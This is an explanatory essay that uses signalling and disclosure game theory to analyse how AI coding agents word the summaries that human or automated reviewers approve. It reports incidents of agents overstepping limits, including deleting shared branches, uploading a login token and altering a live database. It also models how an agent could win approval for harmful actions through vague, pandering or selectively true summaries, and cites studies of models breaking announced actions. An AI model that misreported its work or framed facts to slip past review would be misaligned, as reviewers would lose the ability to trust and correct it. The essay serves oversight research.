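# When an AI Agent Writes the Summary Its Human Reviewer Approves

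## The approval game: an agent proposes, a reviewer decides

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It edits files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, often dozens of times in one task. Some of these actions can do damage, so the software around an agent usually makes it stop at certain points, propose its next step and wait for a human reviewer to approve or reject it. The reviewer could study everything the agent has done and is about to do, but in practice starts from a short, plain-language summary written by the agent.

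Economists and political scientists who study this kind of situation call the informed party who describes the facts the sender, and the party who decides the receiver. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) surveys five reasons a receiver might listen to a sender who is plainly trying to change what she does. The message may be harder to send when the news is bad, the two sides may want the same thing, the receiver may be able to verify the message, the sender may have a reputation to protect, or the sender may have committed in advance to a rule about what it will report. It is not obvious which of these holds for an AI agent.

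Agents are made to ask permission because they sometimes do things their users would not want. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. The post also lists other possible causes: honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model with goals of its own, which the company said it did not then see in practice. From here on, a "harmful" action is therefore one the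 reviewer would refuse if she knew all the facts, whether or not anyone meant harm.

### What the reviewer sees

The smallest approval request is the permission prompt. An example pictured in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows the description "Run the test suite" next to the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and all later commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic review, or say no.

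The description is a summary, the agent's own account of the action it proposes. The exact command is part of the record, which is everything the agent did not write as an account. The record also includes the line-by-line difference between old and new code and the log of tool calls (the individual requests to read, edit or run something). The agent did write the command, but as an instruction to a machine, which will execute it regardless of the description.

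The recorded command alone doesn't tell a reviewer much. `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, so a careful reviewer has to open another file. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer would see a job's identifier in that command. She would have to read the earlier tool calls to learn that the agent had guessed, and she might need to ask a colleague whose job it was.

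Approving a plan authorizes much more work at once. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves. The user can then check each edit individually or start auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead. A user who picks auto mode may read nothing further until the work is finished. The reviewer also has the least to check when approving a plan, because no log of the execution exists yet. She can test the plan's claims about the existing code and look at what the agent read while planning, but she can't check whether the agent will keep to the plan.

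A pull request comes at the end of the work. It is a proposal to merge a finished set of code changes into a project, and it is the normal unit of review on GitHub, the code-hosting service. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025), its agent, Copilot, revises the title and description as it responds to feedback, so that the reviewer can see at a glance what has changed. The agent also leaves a large record. Every step happens in a commit (a saved change), and users can view it in logs, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Elsewhere, GitHub says the session logs contain the tools the agent used and its "internal monologue". Of these, only the tool calls count as part of the record in this report, because the monologue is more text written by the agent.

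GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises reviewers to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly before merging. Where a project requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the work must give them. The description still matters a great deal. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 agent-authored pull requests in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, and they call the description the primary channel through which agents communicate code changes to human reviewers. One mismatch they look for is a description that mentions new tests when the agent changed no test file. A reviewer can catch that in seconds from the list of changed files. A risky change that the agent left out of the description is harder to catch, because nothing in the text prompts her to look for it.

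These requests differ in whether they describe planned or finished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compare three things a coding session leaves behind: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it executed, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software records the log as the calls happen. A plan or a permission prompt describes an action that has not happened, so a reviewer can stop it, but she has no outcome to compare the description with. She can check a report on finished work against a complete log, but if the agent emptied a database, checking the report will not restore the data. A pull request lets her both check the work and stop it. She can compare the description with the code changes the agent has already made, and she can still reject them before they are merged.

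The reviewer is no longer always a person. Since a 2026 version of Claude Code, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks before editing files outside its workspace or running commands that need the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these requests go to the user by default, but a setting sends them to a reviewing agent instead. The two companies give their automatic reviewers different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the bare commands, without the agent's prose and descriptions, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives the agent's visible updates along with tool calls and their outputs. The companies seem to disagree about whether a reviewer is better off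 without the agent's account, and the same question applies to human reviewers.

### Players, payoffs and the approval threshold

In game theory, a game specifies who knows what, who moves when, and what each outcome is worth to each player. The approval game has two players, the agent as sender and the reviewer as receiver. First, chance determines whether the proposed action is safe or harmful. Only the agent learns which, so this is its private information. The agent then writes a summary, and the reviewer reads it and approves or rejects the action. Before reading the summary, the reviewer knows only the probability that an action of this kind is safe. This probability is called the prior, written *p*, and the agent knows it too.

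Real agents know less than the model assumes. An agent that has mistaken a shared resource for its own does not know its action is harmful. But it does know what it looked at and what it skipped, and it can report or omit that information, so the model still mostly applies.

In the running example, the reviewer gets +1 for approving a safe action, −4 for approving a harmful one, and 0 for rejecting either. The zero is only a baseline, and the +1 already includes the benefit of avoiding a needless delay. The agent gets 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if she rejects, whether or not the action is safe.

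After reading the summary the reviewer holds some probability that the action is safe. This is her posterior, written *μ*. Approving then gives her on average

*μ* × 1 + (1 − *μ*) × (−4) = 5*μ* − 4,

which is at least zero exactly when *μ* is 0.8 or more. So 0.8 is her approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety at which she gains by approving. At exactly 0.8 she is indifferent, and the convention is that she approves. The threshold moves with the stakes: if a harmful approval costs *L*, it is *L*/(1 + *L*), so a loss of 99 would push it up to 0.99.

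The best-known example in this literature, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), has nearly the same structure. A prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. She convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least one half, because both kinds of error are equally bad for her. A reviewer of AI agents usually loses more by approving wrongly than by rejecting wrongly, which is why the payoff for a wrong approval is −4.

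Now take two proposals. The "unusual" action belongs to a kind that is safe with probability 0.7, the "routine" action to a kind that is safe with probability 0.9. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. (Anthropic mentions that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but that is a fact about what users do, and the share of safe actions could be quite different.)

If the reviewer knows only the prior, approving the unusual action would give her 5 × 0.7 − 4 = −0.5 on average, so she rejects it and gets 0. Approving the routine action gives her 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, so she approves it. If she could see the truth each time, she would approve only the safe actions and earn an average of 0.7 for the unusual action and 0.9 for the routine one.

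| | Unusual action | Routine action |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that it is safe | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Decision without information | Reject | Approve |
| Reviewer's payoff without information | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer's payoff with full information | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance of approval without information | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of approval with full information | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A reviewer who reasons correctly can always ignore the summary, so 0 and 0.5 are the lowest averages she can get, and 0.7 and 0.9 are the highest. A credulous reviewer can do worse. If every unusual action arrives with a reassuring description and she approves each one because of it, she averages −0.5 and would have done better to reject everything unread.

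The bottom two rows show that the agent has a reason to be informative about unusual actions and vague about routine ones. The reviewer rejects the unusual action by default, and full information raises the agent's chance of approval from 0 to 0.7. She approves the routine action by default, so full information can only lower the agent's chance of approval, since she would then refuse the harmful tenth of cases.

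### From summary to belief

Most summaries fall somewhere between no information and all of it, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior for these. Suppose the agent writes a particular summary with probability *a* when the action is safe and with probability *b* when it is harmful. Then the posterior on reading it is

*μ* = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

The numerator is the chance that the action is safe and the agent writes this summary, and the denominator is the chance that the agent writes this summary whether or not the action is safe.

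Suppose that, among unusual actions, the agent includes the sentence "I checked that nothing else depends on this" in 90% of safe cases and 30% of harmful ones. A reviewer who reads the sentence puts the probability that the action is safe at 0.63/(0.63 + 0.09), or 0.875, and approves. If the sentence is missing, she puts it at 0.07/(0.07 + 0.21), or 0.25, and rejects. She earns 0.27 on average, which is more than zero but well below the 0.7 she would earn with full information. The sentence appears 72% of the time, so her average belief is 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.7, the same as her prior. Little proves the general result that a rational receiver's belief, averaged over all the messages a sender might send, equals her prior. An agent therefore can't make a rational reviewer more confident on average, because if some summaries reassure her, summaries without that reassurance must make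 her less confident.

But the 90% and the 30% came from nowhere. In the game they are the agent's choice, and the reviewer has to work out what an agent in its position would choose to write. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that survives this kind of reasoning on both sides. The version Little uses, called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, has three conditions. For each thing the agent might know, its summary must be the best it can do given how the reviewer responds. The reviewer's decision must be the best she can do given her posterior. And the posterior must follow by Bayes' rule from what the agent actually does, wherever the rule applies. (For a summary the agent never writes, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the theory has to say separately what the reviewer would make of it.)

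The invented frequencies fail the first condition if the agent can write the sentence without effort or penalty and the reviewer can't check it. An agent with a harmful action would always include the sentence, because the reviewer approves the action with it and rejects the action without it. Unless something prevents this, the reviewer's 0.27 disappears.

All of this depends on the modeling assumption that the agent wants only approval. One reason to assume this is that an agent proposes an action as a step in its task, and a refusal leaves the task unfinished. The assumption doesn't require desires in any rich sense, only that the agent's summaries look as they would if they had been selected for winning approval. But Anthropic's overeager agents were trying to serve the user, which suggests that the interests of agents and users overlap a good deal. The evidence on whether agents leave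 things out strategically comes up later.

Other models start from cooperation. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can correct the agent only if it asked. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the human does not lose when the agent gains by acting more autonomously. That model is about when an agent should ask, and the agent never sends a message. In the approval game the agent has to ask, so it chooses only how to word the request. In Claude Code, for example, the software enforces the permission rules, and the model can't waive them.

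The reviewer can therefore expect between 0 and 0.7 on unusual actions and between 0.5 and 0.9 on routine ones, depending on the summary. When can an agent that writes nothing false still frame the facts so that she decides no better than she would from her prior alone? Which facts must she be able to check for the summary to move her toward the top of these ranges? How much changes if someone other than the agent writes the summary?

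## Summaries that cannot be checked

Suppose the reviewer has only the summary to go on. She may have no time to open the record, or the record may be unable to settle the question, as when the agent describes how it will carry out a plan. The summary is then what game theorists call cheap talk. The agent can write one version as easily as another, the reviewer can't check any of them, and none of them binds the agent to anything. The summary affects what either side gets only by changing the reviewer's decision.

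Cheap talk differs from verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold facts but can't state false ones. It also differs from costly signalling, in which a message is harder to send when the news is bad. A successful rehearsal on a copy of the database would be a costly signal if harmful actions were much harder to rehearse successfully than safe ones. A long, careful justification would not be, because writing one takes as much computing time for a harmful action as for a safe one.

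### An agent that always wants approval

An approval is worth 1 to the agent whether its action is safe or harmful, and the agent can use any wording without penalty. If some wordings win approval more often than others, the agent will pick the one with the best chance in either case. So every summary that the agent actually writes must have the same chance of approval.

The reviewer never approves the unusual action, which is safe with probability 0.7. If she ever did, her posterior would have to be at least 0.8 after every summary the agent writes, but her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.7. She always approves the routine action, which is safe with probability 0.9. If she ever rejected it, her posterior would have to be 0.8 or less after every summary, but the average must be 0.9. She would make the same decisions without reading anything.

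Game theorists use the term "babbling equilibrium" for an outcome in which messages carry no information. The summaries could carry a little information and still be useless. An agent might write about safe and harmful routine actions in slightly different styles, so that the reviewer put the probability that the action was safe at 0.95 after one style and 0.85 after the other, but she would approve in both cases.

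This also hurts the agent. It can't get even safe unusual actions approved, because an agent proposing a harmful action would write the same summary. The agent would do better if it could commit to a reporting rule before learning the facts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that the sender in models of persuasion can make this commitment, and that without it those models reduce to cheap talk.

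The result depends on the agent wanting harmful actions approved. If approval of a harmful action left the agent even slightly worse off than rejection, honest reporting would be an equilibrium. With only two states and two decisions, the model has no intermediate case, so representing partly shared interests requires a richer one.

### Partly shared interests

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, supplied that model. In its standard example the reviewer chooses an amount instead of saying yes or no. Say she decides how much computing time to grant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task needs an amount *t*, which only the agent knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. She wants to grant exactly *t*. The agent wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If she grants *a*, the payoffs are

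reviewer: −(*a* − *t*)², agent: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)².

With a bias of 1/20, the agent always wants 0.05 more than the task needs. Exact reports can't last, because if the reviewer believed the agent's figure, the agent would add 0.05 to it. If she subtracted 0.05 to compensate, it would add 0.10, and so on. Reports can last if they are vaguer, with the agent revealing only which of several intervals contains *t* and the reviewer granting the midpoint of that interval.

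The cut-offs between intervals have to leave the agent with no reason to misreport. Call them *t*₁ and *t*₂. When the task needs exactly *t*₁, the agent must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the amount it wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*t*₁ + *b* = ½ × [*t*₁/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2].

Rearranging gives *t*₂ − *t*₁ = *t*₁ + 4*b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. If the lowest has length *x*, three intervals fill the scale when *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is about 0.133. The cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the reviewer grants 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A fourth interval won't fit, because *x* would have to be negative. Her average squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 if she knew nothing.

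The intervals widen because the agent is tempted to exaggerate at every boundary. When the need is just below a cut-off, the agent would like a little more than the message for that interval will get it. It doesn't claim the next interval up because that interval is so wide that its midpoint is too much even for the agent. A larger bias needs a larger overshoot to deter exaggeration, so the intervals have to grow faster and fewer of them fit. *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven and a bias of 0.12 allows two. From 0.25 upward there is only one, so the message conveys no information. Babbling, where messages are uninformative, is also an equilibrium at every level of bias.

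Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions. (In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

Language models don't seem to play the game this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight of them in the sender's role. By default, the models mostly reported the true state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions to maximize payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true state.

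Hasani Balyani and colleagues don't conclude that the models were being honest, though it looks that way. Their receiver was a statistical procedure already fitted to each model's messages, so vagueness would have lowered the model's own payoff. The experiment can't show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them. A human reviewer who took the inflated figure at face value would grant exactly the excess the agent sought. People do make that kind of mistake. In the experiments reviewed in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), human receivers often trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives, and human senders reveal more than the theory predicts.

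### Choosing among several proposals

An agent often has more than one way to finish a task, and this can make its recommendation informative again. Suppose it has two unusual actions available, each safe with probability 0.7 independently of the other, and still cares only about getting one approved. It recommends a safe action if there is one. The recommended action is then harmful only if both are, which happens with probability 0.09. The reviewer's posterior that it is safe is 0.91, so she approves and earns 5 × 0.91 − 4 = 0.55 on average, compared with 0 from a single proposal.

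The agent has no reason to mislead her here, because it doesn't mind which action she approves and can praise one only by passing over the other. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) proved that a sender with information about several things can always make some credible comparison of this sort, provided the receiver knows what the sender wants. In one of the paper's examples, a seller who tells a customer which of two products is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

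Even a known preference for one option needn't spoil the comparison. If the agent gets 1 for approval of a faster action and 0.9 for approval of a slower one, the reviewer can approve the faster one only nine times in ten, and the agent is indifferent again. (For her to be willing to do this, the faster action must be safe exactly 80% of the time when the agent recommends it.)

Still, the reviewer can't tell from a ranking whether the best option is good enough. When both actions are harmful, the agent recommends one anyway and she approves it. The example also assumes that the two risks are independent. If both actions rest on the same guess about which database is live, they are safe or harmful together and her posterior falls back to 0.7. An AI agent also usually writes the list of options itself. If it can pad the list with an action it knows to be harmful, she learns very little from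 the fact that it ranked the other one higher.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes a different problem, which arises even when the agent and reviewer agree about which option is better. In the paper's model, they disagree only about the fallback of rejecting everything, which is worth something to the reviewer and nothing to the agent. One project in the example is worth 1 or 7 with equal odds, and the other is worth 4 or 6. Here we call the first a rewrite and the second a patch, and assume the fallback is worth 5.2 to the reviewer.

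Suppose the agent always recommended the better project. It would recommend the rewrite only when the rewrite was worth 7, and the patch whenever the rewrite was worth 1. A recommended patch would be worth 5 on average, less than the fallback, so the reviewer would accept every rewrite and refuse every patch. But an agent that expected this would recommend the rewrite even when it was worth 1, because a poor rewrite is better for the agent than nothing.

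In equilibrium the reviewer always accepts the rewrite and accepts the patch one time in four. When the rewrite is worth 1 and the patch 4, the agent recommends the rewrite a third of the time, although both sides would be better off with the patch. Che and colleagues call this pandering. By sometimes holding back the weaker patch, the agent raises the average value of the patches it does recommend to 5.2, just enough for the reviewer to consider them. She averages 5.75. If her fallback were worth 5 or less, the agent would rank the projects honestly and she would average 6, so a slightly better fallback leaves her worse off.

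The agent panders toward the rewrite, even though the patch is worth more on average (5 against 4), because pandering depends on how good a project looks once the agent has ranked it above the other. A recommended rewrite is probably worth 7. Even an agent with no wish to do harm might steer a code reviewer toward whatever kind of change sounds most impressive when recommended.

Letting the agent decide would also give her 6, which is better than listening to its advice, but only because this agent always prefers the better project. The agent in the approval game would carry out a harmful action as readily as a safe one, and she would lose 0.5 on average if she let it decide on unusual actions.

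### Honest agents and costly lies

So far we have assumed that the agent lies whenever it benefits from lying. But developers try to train models to be honest, and an agent may be reluctant to write something false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) includes a penalty for lying in the sender's payoff. The penalty can represent the risk of an audit, the effort of faking evidence or a plain aversion to lying.

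Suppose the agent in the approval game receives a penalty *c* for describing a harmful action as safe. If *c* is more than 1, the penalty exceeds the value of an approval, so the agent never lies and the reviewer gets the full 0.7 on unusual actions. If *c* is less than 1, the agent lies less often than it did without the penalty, but the reviewer still gets 0. The agent would gain by faking any summary she was sure to approve. In equilibrium, it lies about roughly 58% of its harmful actions, so after a reassuring summary her posterior probability that the action is safe is exactly 0.8. She is then indifferent about approving, and does so with probability *c*.

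A penalty for lying helps more when the reviewer chooses an amount, because the penalty grows with the exaggeration. Take the computing-time example again, with a bias of 1/20 and a penalty of one quarter of the squared exaggeration. In the equilibrium that follows from Kartik's formulas, an agent that needs 0.4 asks for about 0.59. The reviewer expects the inflation and grants 0.4. If the agent had asked for 0.4, she would have assumed that it needed much less. No agent can ask for more than the maximum, so every agent that needs more than about 0.8 asks for the maximum, and she can't tell these agents apart. Kartik proves that some of this bunching remains however large the penalty is, though it shrinks as the penalty grows.

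Another possibility is that some agents simply tell the truth. Let a known share *h* of agents always report honestly, while the rest call every action safe. The reviewer's posterior after a reassuring summary is

*μ* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)).

| Share of honest agents | Posterior, unusual action | Reviewer's payoff, unusual action | Reviewer's payoff, routine action |
|---|---|---|---|
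| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

For routine actions, every honest agent helps the reviewer, because each one admits to harmful actions that she would otherwise approve. For unusual actions, honesty doesn't help her until the share of honest agents reaches 5/12, or about 42%. Below that, she rejects everything, including the truthful reports. The share she needs rises with the loss from a wrong approval, and is almost 98% if that loss is 99 instead of 4.

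Honest agents also make mistakes. If they miss a third of the harmful cases, each counts as two thirds of an honest agent in the formula, and the 42% rises to 62.5%.

The value of *h* is hard to estimate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games where each player announces an action and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This is a reason not to assume that *h* is close to 1. But the researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models write them, so the figure is weak evidence about how often a model would write a false summary.

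The agents a reviewer deals with may all run on the same model, in which case the honest share can represent the probability she assigns to that model being honest. If that probability is 50%, her expected payoff on unusual actions is still 0.10. But she will actually average 0.7 if the model is honest and −0.5 if it isn't, and she may approve many actions before she learns from the damage which is true.

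## Facts the agent can prove: why silence should count against it

Cheap talk is the worst case for the reviewer, but much of what an agent might put in a summary is easy to check, such as whether it edited any test files, whether it ran the tests after its last change, and which branch a command will delete. If the reviewer, or the software around the agent, always catches such false statements, the game becomes one of verifiable disclosure, and the agent can only choose what to leave out.

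*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains which statements count as verifiable. If a seller states that a box holds ten oranges, anyone can count them. Nobody can check a promise that the product will "make the buyer happy". Nor can anyone check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. By the same test, an agent's statement that "I deleted two files, both created in this session" is verifiable, while "this is a safe clean-up" is still cheap talk.

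A vague statement counts as true as long as it doesn't rule out the actual facts, so silence counts as the vaguest true statement. The seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces.

### How silence unravels

Say an agent's work has one of five quality levels, from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the agent knows which. The reviewer responds with a number equal to the quality she expects, rather than a yes or no. This number might be the hours of further work she authorizes. The agent wants it to be as high as possible, and can either prove the work's level or stay silent.

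If agents at every level stayed silent, the reviewer would respond to silence with 3, the average. But then agents at levels 4 and 5 would do better by proving their level. Once they do, silence comes only from levels 1, 2 and 3, so the reviewer responds to it with 2. Agents at level 3 then do better by proving their level, which lowers the response to 1.5. Agents at level 2 then do the same, and the response falls to 1. An agent at level 1 gains nothing by staying silent, because the reviewer knows that only agents at that level would.

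This is unraveling, and it applies to vague statements as well as silence. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box "at least six apples" when it can hold up to 100. A buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". This reading is sceptical because the buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with the statement.

Grossman stresses that buyers can reason this way without any experience with the seller. They only have to ask what kind of seller would gain by saying so little. A reviewer could therefore apply the argument to a model released that morning.

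*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a shorter proof, which covers any number of facts and any degree of vagueness. A salesman chooses which of his data to show a buyer, who then decides how much to buy. He could always show her everything, so whatever he reports must leave her estimate of quality at least as high as all the data would. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if she never underestimates, she can't overestimate either. She therefore always makes the estimate she would have made from the full data.

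Milgrom had to rule out babbling, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. When facts can be proved, babbling can persist only if the buyer would ignore even conclusive proof, so Milgrom requires her to act in her own interest after any report she might receive. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them is like a buyer who ignores every report, and the agent has no reason to tell her anything.

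Grossman asked whether the law must make sellers disclose information or only stop them from lying. In his model, a ban on lying is enough. By analogy, a developer who could guarantee that an AI agent's statements were true wouldn't also have to specify what its summary must contain. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, likewise found that a decision maker may not need competing sources of information. But she must be strategically sophisticated and know which variables matter and what the interested party wants.

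### What the argument needs

One premise is that the reviewer knows the agent has the relevant fact. If the agent may never have checked whether anything else uses a file, its silence could be innocent. Disclosure must also take no time or effort, since an agent might skip a proof that requires an hour of tests even when the result would be good. Both premises often fail for AI agents, and the next section covers those cases.

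Statements must also be true. Otherwise an agent at level 1 could claim level 5, and the summary would be cheap talk again. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof where checking the facts is too expensive. A manufacturer may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. If the warranty covers the buyer's whole loss, she doesn't need to know the car's quality, and she can take any lesser warranty as a bad sign.

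An AI agent can't pay damages, but it can reduce the reviewer's loss in a similar way by making a backup first. If a tested backup reduced her loss for a harmful approval from 4 to 0.25, her approval threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. She could then approve the unusual action, which is safe with probability 0.7, without learning anything more about it.

The reviewer also has to know what the agent wants. She reads silence as bad news because she knows the agent wants a high number. If half of all agents wanted a low number instead, perhaps because their training had taught them to avoid long tasks, those agents would hide high quality while the others hid low quality. Silence would again be worth 3, and the unraveling would never start.

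The reviewer also has to notice what is missing. In Milgrom's model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a code reviewer often can't. If she doesn't know that a command also erases old backups, she won't notice that the summary leaves this out.

A summary also has to be short, and Milgrom considers a version of the model where the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one he reported. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from the full data.

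Finally, the reviewer must read silence sceptically. Suppose she always treats it as average and responds with 3. Agents at levels 4 and 5 prove their quality, agents at the other three levels stay silent, and the unraveling stops. She keeps responding with 3 to work whose average quality is 2. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, test whether people read silence sceptically enough.

### When the answer is only yes or no

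Unraveling can fail even when all these premises hold, because the argument also assumes that the reviewer responds slightly more favorably to slightly better news. An approval prompt usually doesn't let her do that.

The routine action is safe with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent can prove that the action is safe when it is, but every agent writes only "This updates the build settings", which is true and reveals nothing about safety. The reviewer's posterior stays at 0.9, above her threshold of 0.8, so she approves. An agent with a safe action could prove that it is safe, but it already has approval. An agent with a harmful action would only lose by saying more. Neither has a reason to change its summary, so this is an equilibrium. The reviewer earns 0.5, the same as with no summary, whereas full disclosure would give her 0.9.

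*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) explains this difference from the original models. If buyers would buy more of an excellent product than of a good one, the seller of the excellent product wants them to tell the two apart. But if buyers can only buy or not buy, the seller may not mind if they confuse the two, as long as they buy.

The reviewer rejects the unusual action by default, so an agent whose action is safe gets nothing by being vague and proves that the action is safe. Only agents with harmful actions stay vague, and she rejects those actions. She earns the full 0.7 in every equilibrium.

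The routine action has a second equilibrium, in which the reviewer rejects any summary that doesn't prove the action is safe. Agents with safe actions then supply the proof, so only agents with harmful actions write vague summaries, and she is right to reject them. She earns 0.9, and the agent wins approval nine times in ten. The agent prefers the equilibrium in which she accepts vague summaries, because it then wins approval every time. In Titova and Zhang's model, too, an equilibrium with full disclosure always exists, sustained by scepticism about anything vague.

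| Reviewer's average payoff | Unusual action | Routine action |
|---|---|---|
| She can't check the summary | 0 | 0.5 |
| The agent can prove safety, and she accepts vague summaries of routine actions | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The agent can prove safety, and she rejects vague summaries | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Which of the two equilibria should we expect? It depends on how many agents with safe actions are vague. If a share *s* of them are, along with all the agents with harmful actions, then the posterior after a vague summary is

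*μ* = 0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.1).

This is at least 0.8 when *s* is at least 4/9. So if more than 5/9 of the safe proposals come with proof, the reviewer should reject the vague ones, and then the remaining agents with safe actions have to offer proof too.

A slight preference for openness could be enough to rule out the equilibrium with vague summaries. Game theorists sometimes assume that a sender who would do equally well either way tells the whole truth. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, call this the truth-leaning refinement and credit it to Hart, Kremer and Perry. An agent with a safe routine action is in that position. If more than five ninths of agents lean toward the truth, the vague equilibrium disappears. The preference can be tiny because these agents lose nothing by being open. This is a much weaker requirement than under cheap talk, where an agent's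 aversion to lying had to outweigh the value of an approval before it helped the reviewer with unusual actions.

If agents slightly preferred brevity, those with safe actions would stay vague whenever a vague summary was enough for approval. The sceptical equilibrium would still hold, because agents there can get approval only by offering proof.

The reviewer could also force the change by refusing vague summaries before agents have adapted. Each refusal of a routine action lowers her payoff by 0.5 on average. Once agents do adapt, her average payoff is 0.9 per proposal instead of 0.5, so she recovers the loss from a hundred refusals over the next 125 proposals. The loss may be smaller in practice, because she can send the summary back with a question and the agent can rewrite it at once. The policy is hard to keep to because, while most agents are still vague, approving is the better choice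 in each individual case. If she gives in, agents have no reason to change. An agent may also carry nothing over from one session to the next, in which case it has to be taught through its instructions or training.

### When there are many ways to do harm

So far, each action has been simply safe or harmful. Having only these two possibilities protects the reviewer. The explanation uses Titova and Zhang's benchmark, which is how well an agent could do if it could commit to a reporting rule before learning the facts.

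For the unusual action, the agent does best by sending the same reassuring report for every safe action and for 7/12 of the harmful ones. This leaves the reviewer's posterior at exactly 0.8, as in the example with a penalty for lying, but here she always approves when she sees the report. The agent wins approval 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% under full disclosure, and the reviewer's expected payoff is 0.

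Without commitment, the agent can't follow this rule, because it would have to give up on 5/12 of its harmful proposals, and an agent that already knows its action is harmful would always send the report that wins approval. Titova and Zhang make the same point with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The prosecutor's best rule leads the judge to convict three sevenths of innocent defendants, but a prosecutor who knows the defendant is innocent would always choose the message that gets a conviction.

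Now suppose that harm comes in twelve kinds, each with probability 0.025, such as deleting a colleague's branch, exposing a login token, or altering a live database. The agent writes a summary that truthfully rules out five of these and doesn't mention the other seven. The agent could truthfully write the same summary for any safe proposal, or for any proposal that would do one of the seven unmentioned kinds of harm, but not for one that would do any of the five it rules out.

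The reviewer's posterior after this summary is again exactly 0.8, so she approves, and the agent gets as much as it would have with commitment. The agent has written nothing false, and she may have checked every sentence, but she still earns 0, the same as if she had rejected everything unread. Even with two equally likely kinds of harm instead of twelve, a summary that rules out one and skips the other cuts her payoff from 0.7 to 0.1.

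Titova and Zhang prove a general version. In any equilibrium, the sender must do at least as well in each situation as it would by revealing everything, and the receiver must be willing to make the decision that the message leads to. These two conditions are also sufficient if a given situation always leads to the same decision. The sender can therefore match its commitment payoff if and only if some best rule satisfies the first condition and never leads to approval on some occasions and rejection on others in the same situation.

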